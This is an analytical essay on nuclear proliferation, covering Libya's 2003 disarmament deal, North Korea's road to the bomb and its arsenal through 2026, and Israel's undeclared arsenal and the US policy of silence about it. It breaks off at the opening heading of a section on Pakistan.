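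A bomb would have been little use against the revolt, since the rebels were in Libya's own cities, and it would have made the collapse of the state far more dangerous for everyone else. In September 2011 anti-Gaddafi fighters found thousands of barrels of uranium concentrate in warehouses near the southern town of Sabha, and the IAEA confirmed that Libya had declared concentrate stored there. Nobody could make a bomb from it without an enrichment plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that, because of the 2003 deal, Libya had no remnants of a nuclear programme for anyone to lose or steal. That gives other governments a good reason to want such deals, but it did not help Gaddafi.

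There is little evidence for North Korea's charge that the deal was a trick. Western governments spent the years after 2003 courting Gaddafi, and there is no sign that anyone planned in 2003 to overthrow him later. The 2011 intervention responded to a revolt that nobody had foreseen, and the Arab League had called for a no-fly zone. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm must consider the chance of attack for any reason, so an attack provoked by a revolt raises b as much as one over weapons would. Gaddafi had also become a useful partner against al-Qaida and a supplier of oil, but this did not protect him once Western governments had a reason to turn against him.

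The promise that failed in 2011 was informal, and nothing enforced it. Bush and Blair had left office, and their successors faced few immediate consequences for ignoring it. The case therefore supports the modest version of the lesson well: a stronger state's promise of safety lasts only as long as its leaders see a reason to keep it. It does not show that every deal is a mistake, since Gaddafi got seven years of trade and recognition in exchange for a programme that was making no real progress.

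The other governments' behaviour also fits the modest version better. North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, before Gaddafi fell, so his fall cannot explain why it built them, though it may help explain why it keeps them. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, less than four years after Gaddafi's death and despite Khamenei's speech. But it refused to hand over its programme as Libya had done, and kept several thousand centrifuges running so that it could start again if the other side broke its word.

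## North Korea: how getting the bomb closed off military options

By the time North Korea's foreign ministry denounced the Libyan deal in 2011, North Korea had tested two nuclear devices and nobody had attacked it. It had looked easier to attack in 1994, when it had never tested a weapon, most of its known nuclear plants stood at one site, and the Pentagon had a plan to bomb them. By late 2026 it had dozens of warheads, and the American president was asking for a meeting. The bomb may have protected North Korea, but the country also escaped attack in the twelve years between the 1994 crisis and its first test.

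### The plan to strike Yongbyon

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under Soviet pressure, then put off the safeguards agreement the treaty required. *North Korea Defied Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang, 2018) quotes an American intelligence report which judged that signing had made any weapons programme "much more difficult". Washington had years of warning, as it had with China. By 1988 the CIA had seen signs of a plant for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel, though it had no evidence of a weapons programme.

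Inspectors got in only in 1992 and found evidence that North Korea had separated plutonium without declaring it. North Korea refused to show them suspect sites, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice that June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In May 1994 it began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. The rods held enough plutonium for about five bombs.

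William Perry, then the American defence secretary, and his assistant secretary Ashton Carter later wrote that they had been highly confident of destroying the reactor without spreading radioactivity. A raid could also have hit the plutonium plant and a much larger reactor under construction, which would have made enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year. But a raid could not have destroyed the plutonium North Korea had already separated, because nobody knew where it was. The CIA thought there might be enough for one or two bombs.

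Perry and Carter also expected a raid to start a war. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, American commanders told President Clinton that May that they expected the first 90 days of a war to kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops, not counting civilians, and to cost more than $61 billion. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in Korea, thought as many as a million people might die. These were estimates for a full-scale war, and North Korea might not have answered a raid on one site with a war that its government would probably lose. But even a one-in-ten chance of a war that killed a million people would have meant 100,000 expected deaths.

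South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, learned of the plan in June. *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (Park and Kidron, 2026) describes how he summoned the American ambassador and then protested to Clinton that war would kill countless people and wreck the economy. In his memoir, Kim claims he stopped the raid at the last moment. He probably overstates his role, since Clinton had not ordered a raid. On 16 June, Clinton and his advisers were discussing sanctions and troop reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang with an offer to freeze the programme. Fourteen years later, Kim Young-sam told an American diplomat that he regretted having opposed the strike.

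### The Agreed Framework and its collapse

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactors and plutonium plant and let inspectors monitor them. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, and steps towards normal relations. The freeze held for eight years, during which North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon. It never finished the larger reactors. A raid might have achieved as much, but it would have risked the war that Perry expected.

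Neither side fully kept the bargain. The new reactors ran years behind schedule, and Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil. North Korea secretly bought centrifuge technology from the Khan network, which gave it a second route to a bomb. In January 2002 President Bush grouped it with Iraq and Iran in an "axis of evil", and that October American officials confronted it over enrichment. Washington and its partners stopped the oil, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors and broke the seals on the fuel rods.

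On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. It claimed that the withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The treaty's other members have never formally decided whether the withdrawal was valid. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February, but China and Russia opposed any action, and the Council took none.

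The fuel rods were still in their cooling pond when North Korea broke the seals, so for a few months an air strike could have buried most of the plutonium it was about to gain. It said it had finished processing the rods by the middle of 2003, and the pond was empty when Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited in January 2004. Once the rods were gone, the plutonium could be anywhere, and nobody outside the country knew where North Korea was enriching uranium.

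The United States invaded Iraq in those same months, while inspectors there were finding no nuclear programme. Robert Kelly, a political scientist at Pusan National University, argues in 19FortyFive that the United States came close to striking North Korea in 1994, 2003 and 2017, and that by 2003 Bush was tied down in the Middle East. That explains why Washington did not attack North Korea after invading Iraq, but not why it chose Iraq first. The expected damage explains that choice better, since a war with Iraq did not put an allied capital within range of thousands of guns.

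### The first test

In June 2006 North Korea prepared to launch a long-range missile, and Perry and Carter, by then out of office, publicly urged the government to destroy it on its launch pad. It was in the open, and a cruise missile would almost certainly have hit it. But the strike would have destroyed only one missile, and would have carried some risk of the war they had feared in 1994. Bush declined, and the missile failed soon after launch.

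North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The blast had a yield of less than a kiloton, under a tenth that of the Hiroshima bomb, and few experts thought North Korea could yet put a warhead on a missile. The test therefore added little to the retaliation an attacker had to expect, which still came mainly from conventional weapons. But it confirmed that North Korea had weapons material that no raid on Yongbyon could remove.

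China was angry enough about the test to vote for sanctions, and the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which orders North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. But China and Russia made sure that the resolution authorised no force. Talks led North Korea to shut down Yongbyon in 2007, but the agreement broke down in 2009 and the inspectors left for good. In 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon that no outsider had visited before. The number of targets was growing, and outsiders could only guess the total.

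### The 2017 missiles and talk of a limited strike

North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles in July 2017. In August President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury", and on 3 September it carried out its sixth and most powerful nuclear test, with an explosion well above 100 kilotons. By the winter American officials were discussing a limited strike, nicknamed a "bloody nose". It would destroy one launch site or missile factory, on the assumption that Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, would be too afraid of losing everything to retaliate.

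Such a strike would have destroyed very little. In a letter to two members of Congress in autumn 2017, a Pentagon admiral wrote that only a ground invasion could find and destroy every part of the nuclear programme with complete certainty. The Congressional Research Service estimated that October that a war could kill between 30,000 and 300,000 people in its first days, even if North Korea used only conventional weapons. By then an attacker also risked nuclear strikes on Seoul, Tokyo and American bases.

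Victor Cha, a former Bush official, lost his expected nomination as ambassador to South Korea after objecting to the idea of a strike on North Korea. Writing in the Washington Post in January 2018, he asked how a strike could deter Kim from retaliating if, as its supporters believed, nothing else could deter him. He added that 230,000 Americans lived in South Korea. Trump met Kim that June instead of ordering a strike.

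Kelly (2025), in *My Latest for Foreign Policy, Un-Paywalled*, treats Trump's failure to carry out the threat as showing the value of nuclear weapons. But the conventional danger that had weighed against a strike in 1994 was still there, so nuclear weapons may not fully explain why he held back. Toda Peace Institute's *Tehran, Caracas, Why Not Pyongyang* adds that Trump was more restrained in using force in his first term than in his second. Yet since returning to office he has attacked Iran twice and has not gone back to threatening North Korea. North Korea's growing arsenal explains that difference better than his temperament does.

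### What artillery, China and warheads each deterred

Before North Korea had nuclear weapons, its artillery helped protect it from attack. Its guns and rockets could open fire within minutes, and an attacker could not destroy them all before they did. Popular accounts often exaggerate the damage they could do. Roger Cavazos, a former American military intelligence officer, estimated in 2012 that a barrage aimed at civilians in Seoul would cause about 30,000 casualties in a short time, after which South Korean and American fire would begin to silence the guns. Such a barrage would fall far short of destroying the city, and it could not have saved North Korea's government in a long war, but the threat of it was enough to make a raid on a single reactor seem not worth the risk.

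The United States could decide to attack North Korea, but the damage would have fallen on South Korea. Park and Kidron therefore attribute North Korea's success in getting the bomb to Seoul's refusal to accept the damage of a war. They argue that Israel accepted such damage and so stopped Iraq, Syria and, for now, Iran. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, similarly points out that no ally comparable to Israel was pressing Washington to attack North Korea.

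Their explanation is partly right, since Washington would have found it very hard to start a war from South Korean bases against the will of the South Korean government. But Israel's willingness to strike had a lot to do with its distance from Iraq and Iran, whereas Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery. Park and Kidron concede the difference in geography but reply that Kim Young-sam's later regret shows he could have chosen otherwise. He expressed that regret after North Korea had tested a bomb, when he knew what his caution had allowed but not how much damage a war would have done.

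China's backing deterred an invasion more than a raid. China had sent troops to fight the United States in Korea in 1950, and its 1961 treaty with North Korea promised military help against an attack. In April 2017 the *Global Times*, a newspaper under the Chinese Communist Party, argued that Beijing should answer a surgical strike on North Korea's nuclear plants with diplomatic protests, and send troops only if American and South Korean forces crossed into the North. The editorial wasn't a government commitment, but it fits China's record at the Security Council, where it accepted sanctions but not the use of force. China also supplied most of North Korea's trade, so sanctions never brought the country close to collapse.

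Russia has since added its support for North Korea. The two countries signed a partnership treaty in 2024 that includes a promise of mutual defence, and North Korea sent thousands of soldiers to fight for Russia against Ukraine.

Warheads ruled out the large attack that might otherwise have solved the problem. If North Korea had 60 warheads and an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, the attacker would have less than a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average three would survive. In 1994 the victims of a war would have been Koreans and the American forces in Korea, but with nuclear weapons on longer-range missiles North Korea can also threaten Japan and perhaps the American mainland.

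By the time North Korea had such weapons, its artillery had protected the programme for about two decades, which places the country in the middle row of the earlier worked example. The legal explanation of unequal enforcement also fits North Korea poorly, because the country broke its safeguards duties while party to the NPT.

### The 2022 law on automatic launch

One way to counter a nuclear arsenal is to kill the leader before he can order its use. In 2016 South Korea announced plans to strike the North's leadership if the North used nuclear weapons. North Korea adopted a law in September 2022 that seems designed to defeat any such attack. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the command of the nuclear forces, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. The law also permits North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if, for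 example, it judges that an attack on its leadership, even a conventional one, is imminent.

"Automatically" could mean that officers hold standing orders to launch if they lose contact with Pyongyang, rather than that a computer fires the missiles. Nobody outside the government knows whether such orders exist. Kim would want other governments to believe the threat whether or not they do, but an attacker can't safely assume that it is a bluff, so the law makes killing Kim look much more dangerous. It also increases the risk of an accident, since a false alarm or a broken communications link during a crisis could look like an attack on the leadership.

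### How many warheads North Korea has

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026. SIPRI's estimate was 50 a year earlier and 30 in 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). Other estimates differ mainly because they count different things.

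| Who gave the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| SIPRI, for January 2026 | About 60 | Assembled warheads |
| SIPRI, for January 2026 | At least 90 | Warheads that the available material could make, including those already assembled |
| President Trump, August 2026 | 57 | "Very powerful nuclear weapons"; he gave no source |
| South Korea's defence minister, August 2026 | 80 to 120 | Estimates by private research institutes, which he could not officially confirm |
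| Experts cited in the press, November 2026 | 12 to 15 a year | New material, counted in bombs |
| South Korea's president, January 2026 | Up to 20 a year | New material, counted in bombs |

Estimates of North Korea's arsenal are uncertain partly because its uranium stock is hard to measure. Plutonium production is fairly easy to track, because satellites can detect the heat from a working reactor, and independent experts put the country's plutonium stock at about 40 kilograms. Centrifuge halls, which enrich uranium, are much harder to monitor. The SIPRI yearbook estimates that North Korea had between 330 and 1,860 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025. At 25 kilograms a bomb, that is enough for 13 to 74 bombs. Some designs need less uranium, and thermonuclear ones may need more.

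Nobody outside North Korea knows how many enrichment plants it has, and no inspector has worked in the country since April 2009. Analysts disagree about a site at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Bangkok Post's *North Korean leader tours uranium enrichment site* reported that some experts think it makes centrifuge parts, because it seems to lack the air conditioning that an enrichment hall needs. Croucher's *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea's Little Rocket Man* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 the IAEA used satellite images and North Korea's own photographs to identify a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 groups of linked centrifuges.

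The estimates all show production rising. Outlook India reported in November that North Korea made enough material for about six bombs a year during Trump's first term, less than half the present rate. Kristensen and Korda think nearly all the warheads are lower-yield types and only a few are thermonuclear. They also found no public evidence of a working warhead for an intercontinental missile, so the danger to American cities is less certain than the danger to Seoul and Tokyo.

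### What the Iran war shows about threats to the regime

The United States and South Korea have declared that any North Korean nuclear attack on the South "will result in the end of that regime". Bennett (2026), a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, argues in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* that the war with Iran has undermined this promise. American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, Israeli fighters flew 700 sorties, and both had unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. They killed many of those leaders, but the system of government survived. Bennett doubts that intelligence on Kim will ever be as good and cites the 2022 law as a further obstacle.

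The comparison does not quite fit the threat Bennett describes. Iran faced conventional bombing in a war that its enemies had started and wanted to fight with few losses. After a nuclear attack on Seoul, the United States could use nuclear weapons and might send an army, and it would have far more reason to accept losses. The survival of Iran's government is therefore weak evidence that North Korea's would survive such a war.

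Kim may also care more about his own life than about whether his system outlasts him. Iran's supreme leader died in the war, though its system of government survived. In *Kim Jong-un's nuclear calculus and silent victims*, Lee Kyong-hee notes that North Korea condemned the attack without mentioning reports about the Iranian leader. She suggests that Pyongyang does not want its people to hear that a foreign enemy can find and kill a ruler. If she is right, the war may have made the American threat more frightening to Kim personally, the opposite of Bennett's conclusion.

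Bennett's evidence is more persuasive about an attack meant to disarm or overthrow North Korea. In Iran, the attackers failed to bring down a government that had no nuclear weapons. The same failure in North Korea could lead to a nuclear launch. The Iran war may also have made an accident more likely. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* warns that Pyongyang may now be ready to use nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict because it fears losing them.

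### From disarmament to tacit acceptance

The United States last came close to a disarmament deal with North Korea in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear plants at Yongbyon in return for relief from the harshest UN sanctions. Trump refused because the deal would have amounted to lifting all the sanctions while leaving other nuclear sites untouched. North Korea then expanded production, and in 2023 it wrote its nuclear status into its constitution.

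American military planners began to treat North Korea's nuclear weapons as permanent before American diplomats did. *The Strategic Implications of Recent Iran Developments* (IPUS, 2025) points out that in May 2022 US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, held its first deterrence symposium on North Korea, after previously holding them only on Russia and China. This suggests that planners expected to deter the use of the weapons rather than remove them.

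Kim has used the Iran war to defend his decision to keep nuclear weapons. On 24 March 2026 he told North Korea's parliament that "the present situation clearly proves" the country was right to reject American pressure and "sweet talk" about giving them up. Ada Derana's *Kim Jong Un says Iran war justifies North Koreas decision* (2026), which carries a CNN report, also reports that he would meet Trump only if Washington accepted North Korea as a nuclear power and dropped its "hostile policy".

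In August Trump ordered the Pentagon to cut short exercises with South Korea, predicted a meeting with Kim within the year, and told reporters that Kim had 57 nuclear weapons. "They should have never allowed it," he said, "but he's got them" (The Korea Times' *Trump says N. Korea has 57 nuclear weapons, plans to meet Kim* (2026)). Hankyoreh's *Is Trump about to undo US policy on North Korea's denuclearization?* (2026) explains that the American and South Korean governments had avoided giving a number so as not to seem to recognise North Korea as a nuclear state. Asked whether he still wanted the North to disarm, Trump declined to answer. Kim's sister, Kim Yo-jong, called the shortened exercises unworthy of comment but described the two leaders' relationship as excellent.

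Kim then ignored an offer to meet during Trump's trip to Asia in November. According to Outlook India, he had refused Trump's calls for more than a year. On 25 November he toured two factories for weapons material, and state media published photographs of what appeared to be centrifuges and small tactical warheads. Reuters reported that Kim called the weapons "absolutely irreversible" and said he would treat any denial of North Korea's nuclear status as "an open declaration of war" (Shim, 2026, *North Korea's Kim urges wider tactical nuclear weapons deployment on facility tour*). One South Korean scholar, Lim Eul-chul, thought Kim was demanding more in return for talks, not refusing them for good.

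Kim also complained about selective enforcement. In the full statement, carried in Pan-African News Wire's *Respected Comrade Kim Jong Un Inspects Nuclear Materials Production* (2026), he accuses Washington of spreading nuclear technology to its friends, citing AUKUS, the pact that will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and similar plans for South Korea. The comparison is weak because the NPT does not ban nuclear propulsion and neither country is building a bomb. But submarine fuel can be exempt from routine inspection while it is in use, and Washington would be unlikely to accept that arrangement for an adversary.

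The official American goal is still complete denuclearisation, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio reaffirmed with Japan and South Korea on 30 October. South Korea's unification minister had said in July that Seoul no longer made it a condition for talks, and Victor Cha now argues for a "cold peace" that sets disarmament aside. Croucher favours a freeze on new weapons material, checked by inspectors, in return for limited sanctions relief that Washington could reverse. He argues that acknowledging an arsenal does not mean approving of it, since the NPT would still recognise only five nuclear-weapon states and Resolution 1718 would remain in force.

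Ahn Ho-young, a former South Korean ambassador to Washington, objects that arms control talks would convince Kim that his nuclear ambitions had been vindicated, and that Kim would spend any sanctions relief on his forces. A freeze would also be hard to verify because North Korea may have undiscovered enrichment plants. The alternative is to keep demanding disarmament while the arsenal grows by about ten warheads a year, as SIPRI estimates it has since 2023.

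While defending the war with Iran on 13 November, Rubio gave a reason for treating the two countries differently. He said that Kim was not an expansionist and simply wanted his regime to survive, and contrasted this with what Iran would do with a bomb. North Korea's record doesn't fit that contrast well. It has sent troops to fight in Europe, and it helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, though nobody attacked North Korea for helping Syria.

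## Israel: an undeclared arsenal and an agreement not to ask

Israel assembled its first nuclear devices in 1967, nearly forty years before North Korea's first test. Unlike North Korea, which wrote its nuclear status into its constitution, Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Outside analysts estimate that it has about 90 warheads. In the 1960s American presidents tried to keep Israel from building them, mainly by sending scientists to inspect its reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert. Richard Nixon abandoned the effort in 1969, and no president since has publicly acknowledged the weapons.

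### What the visitors to Dimona saw

France agreed in secret in 1957 to help Israel build the Dimona reactor. Israel could pass the reactor off as a research centre, but a plant for separating plutonium from its fuel would have revealed the weapons project, so Israel built the plant on six floors underground. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes this deception. Avner Cohen is the leading historian of Israel's nuclear programme, and William Burr works at the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that gets government documents declassified. They found an American intelligence report from December 1960 that correctly listed a separation plant at the site. Later reports treated the plant as something Israel had not yet decided to build, and Cohen and Burr cannot explain why.

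Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, said that the Dimona reactor would serve industry, agriculture, health and science. President Kennedy wanted proof, and in 1963 he wrote stern letters demanding that American scientists be allowed to visit twice a year. Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol, agreed only to "periodic" visits. American teams went eight times between 1961 and 1969.

The State Department wanted the 1965 visit to last two full days, with access to operating records and independent measurements. Eshkol refused, saying the scientists must come as guests, not inspectors, and Washington accepted this, according to *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021).

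Three American scientists had ten and a half hours at Dimona on a Saturday, according to their report, which Brown (1965), an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission, sent to Congress. They had asked to start on Friday afternoon, but their hosts said too many people would still be at work. The Israeli timetable left out two uranium plants, and the team fitted them in by cutting lunch from ninety minutes to thirty. The hosts ruled questions about buying uranium abroad "outside the scope of this visit". No American team had yet examined one area, known as the "shop". The scientists nevertheless concluded that there was no near-term possibility of a weapons programme, and that a small separation plant would take perhaps two years to build.

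Israel finished the underground plant at about that time and was making weapons-grade plutonium by 1966. Some Americans suspected this. Two days after the 1965 visit, Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor travelling in Israel, told American diplomats that Israel was already building nuclear weapons. In March 1967 a State Department memo relayed claims from sources in Tel Aviv that Dimona had a separation plant and that Israel could assemble a bomb within six to eight weeks. The American team that visited in April reported flatly that no such plant existed or was under construction. About a month later, as war with its neighbours approached, Israel assembled two or three devices around plutonium cores from Dimona.

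The visits to Dimona failed because Israel chose the day, the route and the buildings. The inspectors in Iraq in 2003, who chose their own sites and mostly arrived without notice, got the answer right. The Dimona visits may have done harm, since American officials hoped to use the findings to reassure Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. But Kennedy's letters got Americans into the site, which suggests Israel would make some concessions under pressure.

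### The understanding of 1969

From 1965 Israeli leaders promised that their country would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets to Israel, asked what the word meant. Warnke thought a state introduced nuclear weapons when it possessed all the parts. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador, thought it did so only by testing a bomb or publicly acknowledging one. Under Rabin's definition, Israel could build an arsenal without breaking its promise. The two governments completed the sale, and each kept its own definition.

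When Nixon took office, Warnke and most senior defence officials wanted him to press Israel to stop developing nuclear weapons, and some were ready to hold back the jets. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) contains the records of the debate. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that doing nothing "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, set out the alternative in a memo of 19 July 1969 (*Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*). He wrote that the United States could not control the Israeli programme and might not want to try. It could perhaps persuade Israel to keep its weapons secret, and that would be enough, because the programme would have international consequences only once it became public. He also warned that telling Israel secrecy was enough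 would make Washington an accomplice with "an indefensible record", and that Israel could still indirectly reveal what it had without breaking any pledge.

Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage. On 29 July Packard and Elliot Richardson, the acting secretary of state, asked Rabin what "non-introduction" meant, whether Israel would sign the NPT, and what it planned to do about missiles. Without that leverage, they got no answers. On 26 September Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, alone, and historians have found no record of what they agreed. Later documents collected in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) suggest that Meir promised not to test, declare or display nuclear weapons, and the White House then stopped pressing her.

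Rabin told Kissinger in October 1969 that Israel would not become a nuclear power. In February 1970 he said that, in light of Nixon's talk with Meir, Israel had no intention of signing the NPT. The White House also ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them, and one of those officials was still trying to schedule the next visit that June.

Nixon never threatened in 1969 to abandon Israel over its nuclear program, so nobody knows how Meir would have responded. Washington is often said to have had no choice, and Debs and Monteiro, for example, treat Israel as an ally too strong for such threats to stop. But Kissinger thought in July 1969 that withholding jets Israel was waiting for might get it to sign the treaty and promise not to possess complete weapons. Israel had already had nuclear devices for two years, so pressure might have limited its arsenal but probably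 would not have removed it.

### How silence keeps sanctions law from applying

In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about Israel's nuclear programme. The CIA believed that Israel had already produced weapons, but the department refused to tell Congress that it was certain. Over the next two years Congress passed two laws that made the answer matter more. The Symington Amendment of 1976 cuts off aid to countries that trade in uranium enrichment technology outside safeguards. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 does the same for plutonium separation technology, and also penalises nuclear tests by states other than the five recognised nuclear powers.

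According to *Is US Aid to Israel Legal Under American Nonproliferation Law?* (2026), neither law takes effect until the executive branch determines that a country has done what the law forbids, and no administration has made that determination about Israel. Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote in a column quoted by The Nation (2024) that if Washington concluded that Israel had exploded a nuclear device after 1977, the law would effectively end all American aid unless the president or Congress waived it.

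Such an explosion may have occurred on 22 September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash, the usual signature of a nuclear blast, over the ocean far south of Africa. A panel of scientists appointed by the White House concluded that the flash probably did not come from a nuclear explosion. Many intelligence officials thought that it did, and that Israel was responsible, perhaps with South African help.

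Veterans For Peace (2024), an American advocacy group, argues that the Glenn Amendment already obliges the president to impose sanctions on Israel, but this overstates what the law covers. Its technology rules apply to trade since August 1977, about a decade after Israel finished its separation plant, and owning a bomb does not by itself trigger sanctions. Silence therefore protects Israel's aid more narrowly, because officials don't have to say what they think happened in 1979 or what Israel has bought abroad since 1977. If the United States confirmed the arsenal, Congress would ask both questions at once.

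On 4 May 2026, thirty House Democrats led by Joaquin Castro of Texas sent Secretary of State Marco Rubio eleven questions about Israel's nuclear weapons (i24NEWS's *30 House Democrats Demand Transparency on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities Amid Iran War* (2026)). They offered to pass legislation if an honest answer would raise issues under sanctions law. They also pointed out that Washington openly acknowledges the arsenals of seven other countries, and that American forces were fighting Iran alongside Israel without Congress knowing when Israel might use nuclear weapons. Ynet's *Democratic congressmen demand Trump break silence on Israel's nuclear arsenal* relays a Washington Post report that unnamed American officials feared Israel's threshold for using the weapons was lower than they had assumed.

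When Rubio was asked in Congress a month later whether Israel had nuclear weapons, he replied that "most of the world assesses they do" (Dominican Republic Post's *Does Israel have nukes?* (2026)). He attributed the judgement to others without committing the American government to a position.

### The argument for hiding a violation

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that exposing rule-breakers can weaken a rule, although most people assume it strengthens it, and uses a formal model to show when. In the model, an enforcer learns that one state has secretly broken the rule. A second state can only guess whether it has, and must decide whether to build a bomb of its own.

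Let G be the onlooker's gain from having a bomb, M the extra value of that bomb if its neighbour has one too, R the value that it places on keeping the rule itself, and q the chance that it gives to the neighbour having broken it. The onlooker arms if

G + q × M > R

Suppose G is 10, M is 40 and R is 30. If an onlooker puts q at 0.3, the left-hand side is 22 and the onlooker stays within the rule. If the enforcer publishes proof, q rises to 1, the left-hand side rises to 50, and the onlooker arms.

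In the model, the enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply, and hiding a violation has a small drawback for it. If exposure would make the violator back down, the enforcer reveals the violation, and both the violator and the onlooker comply. The enforcer conceals a violation only when it cannot make the violator back down and the onlooker would arm on proof but not on suspicion. In that case exposure would leave neither state complying, while silence keeps the onlooker compliant. If the onlooker can work out the truth for itself, concealment achieves nothing, so the enforcer always reveals the violation.

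Exposure can also do damage without frightening anyone, because a state that learns how many others are cheating may decide that breaking the rule is less shameful than it had thought.

Carnegie and Carson tested the model against declassified American records. They found that Washington hid what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and pre-1990 Iraq, and publicised programmes that it expected to stop, including those of Taiwan and South Korea. Alliances do not explain this pattern well, since India and Iraq were not allies and Taiwan and South Korea were. Kissinger's memo also fits the model closely. American officials worried that Arab states would ask Moscow for nuclear protection, and that countries such as India, Japan and Sweden might build their own bombs.

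The Israeli case is weakest on the condition that the enforcer cannot reverse the violation. Nixon's advisers disagreed about whether the United States could make Israel reverse course, and he chose not to find out. A government that wants to avoid a quarrel with a friendly state has a strong motive to conclude that pressure would not work.

The argument is also weaker now. It depends on onlookers being unsure, and few governments have been unsure since 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave his evidence to a British newspaper. With q close to 1, American silence no longer hides anything that would change a neighbour's decision, though it may spare Arab governments from having to respond in public. Carnegie and Carson also concede that if states know the enforcer sometimes hides violations, they may suspect hidden bombs where there are none.

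### Israel's defence and the Arab demand for a zone

Israel's defenders point out that it never joined the NPT. It did mislead the United States about Dimona, which was a breach of trust but did not violate a treaty. They also argue that Israel gave its neighbours less reason to arm because it never tested a nuclear weapon or boasted of having one.

The history partly supports them. Egypt, the Arab state best placed to build a bomb, ratified the NPT in 1981 and has not built one. But by then it had made peace with Israel and was receiving large amounts of American aid, which may explain its restraint better than Israel's silence does. Secrecy also did not reassure Iraq, which first considered building a bomb because it feared Israel's.

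Arab states complain that they accepted limits that Israel escaped. According to a 1969 White House memo quoted by Israel National News, every Arab country except Algeria and Saudi Arabia had signed the NPT, and Israel had not. *Who can(not) have a nuclear weapon*, an opinion piece by Swain, a professor of peace research at Uppsala University, makes the related objection that India was sanctioned after declaring its bomb in 1998, while Israel hid its own and received military aid. American law does penalize a state more for announcing a bomb than for hiding one, and a state with a powerful ally can exploit that.

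Arab governments have mostly pursued the complaint by asking for a Middle East without nuclear weapons. Iran and Egypt first proposed such a zone at the United Nations in 1974, and in 1990 Egypt widened the idea to cover chemical and biological weapons. In 1995 the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for the zone, and in return Arab states accepted the NPT's indefinite extension. In 2010 NPT members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012. Washington announced in November 2012 that the conference would not take place, and in 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada blocked the final document of an NPT review over a plan to set a new date for the conference. The UN General Assembly then called its own yearly conference, which first met in 2019 without Israel or the United States.

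Israel says it could accept a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons only after a lasting regional peace in which its neighbours recognise it. It also points out that Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all belonged to the NPT when they broke their safeguards duties, so another treaty would be a poor substitute for a deterrent. Arab governments reply that Israel can postpone disarmament indefinitely by requiring peace first, and that its arsenal is one reason the region is insecure.

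Even if the two sides agreed on the order of steps, the zone would conflict with the understanding of 1969. Inspectors could not confirm that the region was free of nuclear weapons without learning how much plutonium Dimona had made and what became of it. Israel would have to disclose its past arsenal, as South Africa did in 1993 after secretly dismantling its bombs, and Washington would have to stop pretending not to know about it.

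## Pakistan: sanctions waived for a needed ally

In April 1979 President Carter made the finding that cuts off a country's aid under the nonproliferation laws against Pakistan, which no president has done with Israel. His successors restored the aid in 1981, stopped it in 1990, added penalties in 1998 and lifted nearly all the penalties in 2001. Pakistan stayed outside the NPT throughout, so its treaty status cannot explain these changes. Its nuclear programme kept advancing whether or not it received aid. The timing of the changes matches the wars in Afghanistan much more closely.

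### Aid stopped and restored

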